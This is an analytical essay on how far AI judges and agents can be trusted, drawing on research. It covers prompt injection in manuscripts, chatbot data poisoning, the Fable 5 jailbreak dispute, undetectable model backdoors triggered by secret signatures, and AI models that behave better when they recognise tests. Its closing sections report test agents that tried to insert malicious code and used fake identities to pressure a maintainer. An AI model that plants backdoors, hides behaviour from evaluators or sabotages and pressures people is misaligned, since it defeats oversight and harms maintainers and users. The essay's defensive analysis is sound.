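In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, was responsible for stocking the shop, setting prices and avoiding bankruptcy. Anthropic later admitted that the shop lost money over time and that employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss.

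The Wall Street Journal then tried a newer version in its newsroom. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius began with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 by itself. Reporters persuaded it to set all its prices to zero. It gave away nearly all its stock, bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and ordered a live fish. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* put the losses after three weeks at more than $1,000. The Journal's account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, describes the business as bankrupt.

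A limit on each purchase doesn't limit the total. Thirteen purchases of $80 come to $1,040, and giving goods away doesn't count as a purchase. The trial also had a second AI, Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius, but both accepted a fake board resolution that staff produced. A supervisor that sees the same forged document as Claudius adds little protection unless it checks with someone on the real board.

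In Anthropic's office, newer models did better at the same job. The Decoder reported that the second phase of the experiment, also under Seymour Cash, made a profit and had few loss-making weeks. The office and newsroom trials weren't a controlled comparison, because the customers differed and the software may have too. But the reporters were trying to break the system, so their trial was closer to a test of robustness, while the office profits mostly measured capability. Claude isn't the only model that can be manipulated, since OpenAI's attacking AI got bargains out of a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

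### Text planted for machines to read

Researchers hid instructions to AI referees in 18 manuscripts counted in 2025. A referee's advice helps decide what gets published, and publications help researchers win jobs and grants. But the count shows only that people tried to influence the reviews. A paper with a hidden instruction may have deserved its good review, or a human editor may have ignored the AI's opinion, so the harm from these attempts is unknown.

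People could discover the hidden instructions in these manuscripts because the text was still searchable in the files. An author who polished an abstract to please an AI referee would leave no hidden text to find. Newer models resist hidden instructions better in benchmarks, but these manuscripts don't show whether they also do so as referees.

Bad actors can also plant falsehoods where a chatbot will look for answers. A pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda has published millions of articles that few people read, apparently so that AI systems will pick up its claims. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false stories from the network, and the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues put different questions to four chatbots and found a rate of about 5%. The researchers argued that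 chatbots drew on the network mainly when reliable sources had published little about a subject.

The lower figure doesn't prove the chatbots had improved, because the two groups asked different questions. The harm is also hard to measure, since a person who believes a false answer usually doesn't know it was false.

### A false identity

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to help break into computer networks, and it concluded that the Chinese state was behind them. The hackers had told Claude they were security testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems. They targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few.

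Real testers make many of the same requests, so knowing more about computers would not have helped Claude tell whether these people were lying. For its later model Fable 5, Anthropic decided to block high-risk work of this kind for everyone until it has better ways to identify legitimate users. The newer model turns away honest testers too, so it may be harder to misuse in the same role without being any better at spotting a liar.

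### The Fable 5 dispute

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, and released Fable 5 to the public with filters against dangerous requests about hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately made these filters block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic had already warned repeatedly that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, as Fortune (2026) noted.

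Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past the filters. According to Fortune, Amazon told Anthropic promptly, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) instead reported that Jassy called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, to express concern about jailbreaks. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

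The next day, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it didn't explain. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Early that evening, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

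The order seems to have been meant to keep the model unavailable. When Amodei told the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that the order meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work frozen halfway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Britain asked for an exemption, but the administration refused. The order therefore also threatened to shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which helps test Anthropic's safeguards.

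#### The government's case

Lutnick wrote to Amodei that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes a fuller explanation from the White House adviser David Sacks. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, the government reluctantly imposed the controls only after Amodei refused.

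In a post reported by Tom's Hardware (2026), Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency for lobbying to have Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon and then keeping a version of it on sale after someone got past the filters. The accusation has some merit, because a company that says only its filters make a model safe to release should respond quickly to a credible report that they have failed. An official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway. This complaint is weaker, since the same is true of every model on the market.

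In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said such assessments came from the department's AI testing centre, CAISI.

#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic responded to the order the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had seen the bypass used to find a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Testers inside and outside the company had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant. It argued that if regulators recalled every model with one narrow weakness, companies would essentially have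 to stop releasing new ones.

The company later disclosed that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. But every other model the company tried could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the release and that nobody had objected.

The safeguards were probably less solid than thousands of hours of testing might suggest. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own report on the model. According to that report, Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, then extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

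#### An outside assessment

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris to read Amazon's report. She runs the security company Luta Security and has helped negotiate international export controls. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the researchers had got Fable to do ordinary defensive work, which is among the most useful things such a model can do. She thought that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She also thought the controls would hurt defenders, while attackers could turn to foreign models that would soon be about as good.

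Moussouris said Anthropic isn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. More than 80 security specialists supported Anthropic in an open letter, but she noted that her colleagues had signed without seeing the evidence. A source familiar with the administration's thinking dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", which doesn't answer her technical argument.

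FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a far more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. If that were true, Moussouris and Anthropic would both be badly wrong about what the bypass did.

A demonstration can also understate a failure. Mowshowitz, who thinks the order was absurd, compares this argument to a bear that escapes from its cage and eats only two flowers. Nobody got hurt, but the keeper should still worry about the open cage. Mowshowitz proposes an experiment to check whether the bypass was a serious failure. Testers would take real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos had found and weaker models had missed. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would look for it, once with Fable and the bypass and once with the weaker models. If Fable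 did no better, the bypass would have given an attacker nothing that the weaker models didn't already offer.

On the published evidence, Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor. Its handling of the report is harder to judge, because the two sides disagree about whether the company refused to act. Even Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should, for political reasons, have taken Fable down while it argued. A pause of a few days, while government and company testers reproduced the result together, would have disrupted users much less than the nearly three weeks they lost.

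Politics also makes the government's motives hard to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A judge temporarily blocked that label. In *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, Brown suspects that the export order was further retaliation, but Sacks denied this.

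#### How Fable came back

Goertzel proposed checking a model's answers in response to the idea that Fable should return only when nobody could jailbreak it. It isn't clear that the government ever formally demanded this. Axios listed a jailbreak-proof model as one option for ending the dispute, with the warning that it might be impossible, but did not attribute the idea to a named official. Sacks had publicly asked only for a fix to the reported problem.

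The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. None of these terms requires perfect resistance, but Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

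Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the filter stops a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that CAISI, a government body, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The government had found the old safeguards inadequate in June.

Moussouris was partly right about the fix. Anthropic could block the technique, but the new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Because most programmers aren't attackers, even a filter with a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 99% of those and 2% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 attacks and about 20,000 harmless requests, or about 200 for every attack blocked. In July,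 Moussouris complained that Fable was back but defenders were still being slowed down.

### What a regulator can reasonably demand

A regulator can't reasonably demand a model that nobody can jailbreak. No developer knows how to build one that is still useful, and if every product breaks a rule, officials can choose which company to punish. Members of Congress had a similar worry about the Fable order. Kessler told them that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Axios reported that OpenAI, which had to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, also didn't want case-by-case approval to become permanent.

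Regulators could instead grade each jailbreak by the harm it makes possible. Working with Amazon and other partners, Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond their existing tools, works for more kinds of attack, needs less effort to use or is easier to find out about. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere scores 0 regardless of the other factors. The Fable bypass would presumably score 0, because weaker models could do everything Amazon had demonstrated.

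This seems sensible for a single finding, but it makes the standard depend on what other companies do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at the time would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, if one company released a dangerous model with hardly any filters, getting past the filters on everyone else's models would stop counting as serious. Accurate scoring also requires someone to find out everything a jailbreak can do, because a demonstration that shows only part of it will get too low a score.

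Another possibility is to measure how much it costs to break a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's July 2026 tests of four leading models. FAR.AI automatically combined known tricks to search for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. Finding one that worked in every field tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000.

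FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard consisting only of attacks that some developer's defences already stop. A regulator could fairly insist on this, since a company that fails can't say that the task is impossible. But the standard is low. The estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort, and the foreign intelligence services that worried Lutnick could easily afford $14,000. FAR.AI tested Fable after Anthropic had added the new filter, so its results can't establish how well the model resisted attacks in June.

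Someone also has to decide how serious a new jailbreak is while people still disagree about it, and for now developers mostly decide for themselves. Gleave and his co-authors complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings and set their own timetable for repairs. CNAS recommends a permanent government process that would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and then choose a response to match the danger. The response could be a patch, an identity check for users or, in the worst cases, withdrawal of the model.

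With such a process, a regulator could require developers to make their models resist every attack that competitors' models already resist, let outsiders search for new attacks before release, and fix serious weaknesses by a deadline. The regulator would still have to accept that some attacks will succeed, though fewer against a model that could help someone shut down a power grid than against one that runs a snack shop.

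None of these scales fits the grant judge very well, because a higher score gives an applicant no dangerous ability. A funder would do better to ask whether cheating pays. If an attack costs C to prepare and works with probability p, and the grant is worth V to the applicant, then cheating pays on average when

pV > C.

For a grant worth £500,000 and an attack that works 5% of the time, pV is £25,000, so an attack that cost £11,000 to find would be well worth the money. The funder could discourage cheating by banning anyone it catches, but it would first have to detect the cheating.

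## How trust in a judge is established

A funder that can't detect every cheat has to decide how far to trust its judge without seeing all of the judge's mistakes. People face a similar problem whenever they rely on someone who knows more than they do. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree if the novice knows too little to check either answer. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

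### Evidence a novice can use

A novice listening to a debate usually can't tell whether a technical claim is true, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other misses several. Goldman counts this as inconclusive evidence of greater expertise. He gives less weight to quick, smooth delivery, because a well-coached witness can manage it without knowing much. Language models make this problem worse, since they can write fluently about subjects they get wrong. The Polish judge who at first thought an AI's exam answer looked legitimate had the expertise to find its mistakes on a careful reading, which a novice would lack.

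Agreement between experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. If the odds start at 1 to 1, her endorsement raises them to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A second expert who is just as reliable and works independently raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. In general, the two endorsements multiply the odds by

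[P(X endorses | true) / P(X endorses | false)] × [P(Y endorses | X does, true) / P(Y endorses | X does, false)].

If Y repeats whatever X says, the second fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, whose number adds nothing to the guru's credibility. The fraction is also 1 if Y copies X only some of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to copy X when X is right than when X is wrong. Ten copies of one AI model are much like the guru's followers. Models from different companies probably fall between those followers and independent judges, because they learned from much of the same text.

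Credentials are also a form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider basic. An AI's benchmark scores serve a similar purpose, though most measure capability rather than robustness.

Bias can distort an expert's opinion even when the expert is sincere. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI judge has no salary to protect, but some of its developer's customers and investors may apply for grants.

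Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about whom to trust. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can check the prediction by looking up on the day. Verdicts are harder to check. A court learns whether a defendant it released came back for trial, but never learns whether one it jailed would have. Similarly, a funder sees how the projects it funded turned out, but not the ones it rejected. And if a judge earned its record on honest applications, that record is little evidence of how it will treat dishonest ones.

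### Why courts need more than able judges

Trust in a judge rests partly on protections that don't depend on her intelligence. She has to step aside, or recuse herself, from her brother's trial. American federal judges keep their posts for life and Congress can't cut their pay, which makes them harder to threaten. Courts restrict private conversations between a judge and one side. Judges publish reasons for important rulings, higher courts hear appeals, and Congress can remove a judge for serious misconduct.

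These protections sometimes fail. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), law professor Eugene Volokh cites a book's claim that in Chicago in the 1970s and 1980s, half the judges in the country's largest circuit court system would take bribes or give in to pressure. He therefore thinks it is unfair to compare AI judges with an ideal human judge.

The same protections would need substantial redesign for an AI. Whoever writes a language model's instructions or installs its updates can change its verdicts, so those people need to be independent too, even though nobody can bribe the model itself with money. Volokh imagines a developer large enough to appear often in court as a party. Its AI would have to be recused from all of those cases, and the court would need another judge available.

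An appeal from an AI judge also has to go to a person or a substantially different system, because another copy of the same AI would probably repeat the first one's mistake. Removing an AI judge is harder too. A court system can replace one corrupt judge without much disruption, but if a single AI decides most cases, withdrawing it could stop the courts altogether. Officials would then be tempted to keep using an AI they knew to be flawed.

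### Whether people accept AI judges

Americans have mostly been wary of letting software make legal decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review of surveys, cites a 2018 Pew Research Center poll in which 56% of respondents found it unacceptable to use a program to assess the risk of releasing prisoners on parole, while 42% found it acceptable. It also cites a 2024 study that found a general preference for human judges, though members of racial and ethnic minorities were more approving of AI judges.

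Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested possible reasons for this preference. In their first experiment, 1,710 Americans read about John, who wanted a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a light sentence for manslaughter, and who lost in every version. The researchers varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how the decision was made. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

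They rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower on average, and the gap didn't differ significantly between the three stories. A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 points. A hearing raised the rating by 0.29 points in that experiment and an understandable decision raised it by 0.30, with no clear difference between human and algorithm. If these effects simply add up, an algorithm that offers both scores

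−0.58 + 0.29 + 0.30 ≈ 0

relative to a human judge who offers neither. So people might consider an AI court as fair as a human one if it gave them a hearing that the human court would not. A human judge who offered the same things would still come out ahead.

Participants had read that both the human and the algorithm were highly accurate, but the gap still seemed to come more from doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that it couldn't understand John. If so, good evidence of accuracy might shrink the gap. Attitudes to new technology can also change quickly. Volokh points out that American approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978, the year of the first birth.

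People may be more open to AI when the task is sharing out money. In the online experiment reported in *Ruled by robots* (2024), over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a person for decisions about redistribution. Yet they rated the decisions more favourably when a person had made them.

Adding a human reviewer makes a large difference to how people view AI judges. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found that people viewed joint decisions by a human and an AI much as they viewed human decisions. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) found, in two experiments with 7,651 people, that giving a human the final say removed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, even when the human barely reviewed the algorithm's recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative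 participants but only partly among Black liberals. An earlier research summary by ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam, reported that Black participants saw a smaller gap to begin with.

The researchers warn that this makes "human-washing" possible, where a token human reviewer makes a bad algorithm look legitimate. A funder could gain its applicants' trust by having an officer click "approve" on every score, without making the judge any harder to manipulate. Public acceptance is therefore poor evidence that a judge deserves trust. The stories about John also include no attempt to trick the algorithm, so they can't show how people would react if they knew someone could trick it.

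### Volokh's test

Volokh proposes evaluating an AI judge by its results. The AI and perhaps ten average human judges would each write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts would evaluate the opinions without knowing who wrote which. If the AI's opinions persuade the panel at least as well as the average human's, he would in principle accept it as a judge. It wouldn't need to match the best judges, because courts can't fill every post with them.

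Volokh would introduce AI judges gradually. An AI might start as an interpreter, then write briefs for lawyers, then draft opinions for human judges. If the judges kept adopting its drafts, the courts could let it decide cases itself. For questions of fact, he would test accuracy instead of persuasiveness, using realistic scenarios in which the organisers know which witnesses are lying.

Volokh also requires adequate protection against hacking and against what he calls glitch exploiting, in which a litigant learns that certain irrelevant words sway the judge and puts them in a brief. He thinks these dangers could be worse for AI judges than for human ones. Suppose 1,000 human judges each decide 100 cases a year. Someone who corrupts one of them can influence 100 cases, but someone who finds a flaw in an AI that has replaced them all can influence 100,000. People also know roughly what mistakes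 human judges make and doubt that magic words would win a case before one, but nobody can be as confident about an AI.

The persuasion test can't establish that this second condition holds, because its ten cases are ordinary and so it measures capability. It may even reward a weakness, because Volokh's AI would construct arguments for each possible result and choose the most persuasive. Experiments on AI graders have shown that wording alone can make a wrong answer more persuasive to a model. The expert panel would notice this only if the final opinion contained a mistake they could see.

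Volokh expected that armed forces would need to solve the same security problems for their own AI, and that courts could then use their solutions. That may happen, but a court's task is harder in one respect, because it has to accept arguments from both parties and tell them how it decided, whereas an army can hide its system from the enemy and restrict who communicates with it.

### Whether the reasons have to be real

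In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) objects to AI judges, even ones that never make a mistake. The argument begins with a Martian who knows the position of every particle and can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. A second creature, the syntax monster, makes the same predictions from patterns in earlier texts. Suppose each rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian's true answer is about particles and the monster's is about patterns of words, so neither addresses whether Tom ought to pay.

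According to Ebrahimi Afrouzi, an AI judge is in the same position because it works from statistical correlations. It can give excellent legal reasons, but those reasons aren't what produced the verdict. A good legal system should require the actual basis of a decision to be something that could justify it. This matters most in hard cases, where several outcomes are defensible and the losing party's main reason to accept the result is that the court reached it properly. Having a human judge reconsider every case would fix the problem but make the AI redundant.

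Volokh deliberately asks an AI only to give reasons that support its decision, not to report how it reached the decision. He can reply that human judges' published reasons may not be their real ones either. For example, sympathy for the defendant affected the federal judges' verdicts in the war crimes experiment, but none of them mentioned it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that people can at least decide for reasons, and that this capacity doesn't reduce to the brain processes underneath it, whereas an algorithm's workings do reduce to electronics.

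The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a language model can't respond to reasons because it is a system of correlations. That description doesn't settle the question, just as describing a brain as a system of cells doesn't settle it for a person. Experiments can address part of the question. GPT-5 gave opposite answers about the same car crash when the governing rule changed, but its answer stayed the same whichever party was more sympathetic. The rule evidently influenced its verdict, though this doesn't prove that the model treated the rule as a justification.

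Even so, the objection describes manipulation well. An AI might raise an application's score because of a hidden sentence, then justify the score with a page about the project's scientific merit. The reasons on that page had nothing to do with the score, and a funder that reads only the page will not learn about the hidden sentence.

### Software that nobody can fully inspect

Long before language models, programmers faced a similar gap between what they could read and what a computer did. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described it in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Thompson showed that a corrupt compiler could insert a backdoor, or secret way in, when it translated the program that checks passwords. It could also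 insert the code that does this into every new version of itself. Somebody could then delete that code from the compiler's source, and it would survive in the working compiler, so a person who read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong.

Independent rebuilding is a partial answer. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a method in which a tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the source again. If the final file is identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler probably matches its source. The check fails only if both compilers contain the same trick, which is unlikely if different people made them, so the second compiler serves the same purpose as Goldman's independent experts.

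Rebuilding an AI judge would mean training it again, which can be very expensive. Even without tampering, two training runs rarely produce identical files, because chips working in parallel add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. An exact match would show only that the stated data and training program produced the judge. If someone had planted documents in the data to bias the judge, the rebuilt judge would have the same bias.

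Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. In 2009 researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, written in about 8,700 lines of C. The original proof assumed that the compiler was correct, so it did not rule out the compiler attack Thompson described. A larger obstacle for an AI judge is that nobody can write a specification for "fund the best research". A funder could still verify parts of the system around the judge, such as the software that removes applicants' names or stops any payment above a fixed limit.

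Volokh worries about a backdoor that makes an AI supreme court vote a certain way only when a case contains a secret cue. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that such a backdoor can be impossible to find in practice. In one of its constructions, the corrupted model behaves normally unless its input carries a valid digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Testers without the key have practically no chance of producing one by accident, so they could run the model for years and see nothing unusual.

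That construction defeats testers who can only run the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result: for certain simple kinds of model, even someone who can read every number in the model can't efficiently tell whether it has a backdoor. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, and the stronger one doesn't cover today's large language models. The theorems show that even a thorough inspection won't always find a backdoor, though they don't show that anyone has planted one in a real judge.

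A funder may be able to weaken a backdoor without finding it. It could have another program reword each application before the judge reads it, which would probably destroy a cue that depends on exact wording. But rewording would leave lies intact and might remove details an honest applicant had chosen carefully.

### An open judge or a closed one

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a dilemma about AI judges in his 2024 essay *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*. Outsiders can't check how a closed model works and have to trust whoever runs it, but opening the model lets an attacker practice attacks on a private copy. Volokh had noticed the same conflict in 2019. He thought publishing the program would help people find backdoors and test for racial bias, but would also let a litigant run thousands of versions of a case through it to find the most successful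 one.

Cryptography can ease the first half of the dilemma. An operator can publish a digital fingerprint of a secret model and later prove that this model produced a given verdict. That would stop the operator from secretly swapping the judge between cases, but wouldn't show that the judge was any good. A funder could also let a few inspectors examine the model in confidence. Applicants would have to trust the inspectors, and an inspector who held a grudge or took a bribe could help someone rehearse against the model.

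Secrecy is only a partial defence, because people who can submit applications and see the scores learn something from each score, and attacks developed on one model often work on others.

In 2025, Buterin argued against giving one AI the job of allocating funds, because people would fill their applications with instructions to hand over the money. He preferred an open market where anyone could contribute a model or demand a spot check, with a human jury evaluating the result. He expected this to be more robust because the models would differ and because their owners and outside speculators would profit from finding one another's mistakes.

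At a grant office, several models might score 400 applications, of which 40 win. If a jury reviews 20 of the 400 at random, any given cheat has a 5% chance of being reviewed. Choosing the 20 from the winners instead raises that chance to 50% for a cheat who wins. This deters cheating much better, since a cheat gains only by winning. But it would never uncover an honest project that the models had wrongly rejected, so the jury should probably review a few rejected applications too.

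The scheme still relies on the jury. Models rewarded for predicting its verdicts will learn its prejudices, and a consistent lie may fool both the jury and the models. The contributors might also collude with applicants or build their models on the same few open models. But Buterin's design uses rival parties, which a grant office usually lacks.

### What tests and panels can show

Suppose a funder tests its judge on 300 randomly chosen applications and finds no failures. A judge that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 with probability

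0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%.

The funder therefore can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of nearly 1%, or about 100 failures in 10,000 similar applications.

This calculation applies only to applications like those in the test. It is a poor guide to deliberate attacks, such as a strange sentence that appears in none of 10,000 past applications but gets any project funded. Testing another 3,000 random applications would hardly help. The funder would learn more by paying skilled people to search for such a sentence.

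A panel of judges can help if the members make different mistakes. Volokh suggests choosing several good programs from different vendors and requiring them to agree unanimously or by a large majority, as engineers do with critical systems. Suppose a certain kind of deception fools each of three judges 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that it fools at least two of them is

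3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and all share the same flaw, their majority verdict is also wrong 10% of the time. Real panels are likely to fall between this case and one where the judges' errors are independent. Suppose a shared flaw fools all three judges together 5% of the time, and separate flaws account for the rest of each judge's errors. The majority is then wrong about 5.8% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind could lower this towards 5%, but no further.

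The 2.8% figure also holds only if the applicant doesn't choose the deception with the whole panel in mind. If he can rehearse against all three judges, he will look for a text that fools two of them at once. Such a text may exist even if the judges fail independently on ordinary applications. Requiring unanimity would force him to fool all three, but it would also let any one judge block a good project by mistake.

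### A judge that recognizes tests

Testing a judge's honesty or robustness usually involves pretence. The funder writes a fake application, gives it to the judge as if it were real and watches what happens. A judge that is good at spotting invented pilot studies may also notice that the whole application is invented. It could then be more careful during tests than in ordinary work, either because it is hiding something or only because its training rewarded caution in situations that looked like tests.

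Suppose a judge fails 10% of the time in ordinary use but recognizes 90% of tests and never fails those. Testers will see a failure rate of

0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 1%.

More tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in the wrong figure.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has studied this problem in AI agents. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell such tests from real use. In a summary, UK AISI acknowledged that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's methods might miss this.

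Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude worked on the open internet during cybersecurity tests because an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that trusts what its testers say can therefore do real damage while believing its actions have no consequences.

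*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports a separate incident in which agents in the institute's own tests tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in configurations that are not commercially available.

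If a newer model attacked less often in the same test, it might be better behaved, or it might have suspected that it was being tested. The attack rate alone couldn't show which. Interviewing the model might not help either, because a model that recognizes tests may also recognize an interview and give the answers its questioners want. A funder would have the same difficulty with a judge that became better at spotting deception. To test the judge fairly, the funder would need a fake application that the judge can't distinguish from a real one, but if the funder can write one, a dishonest applicant may be able to as well.
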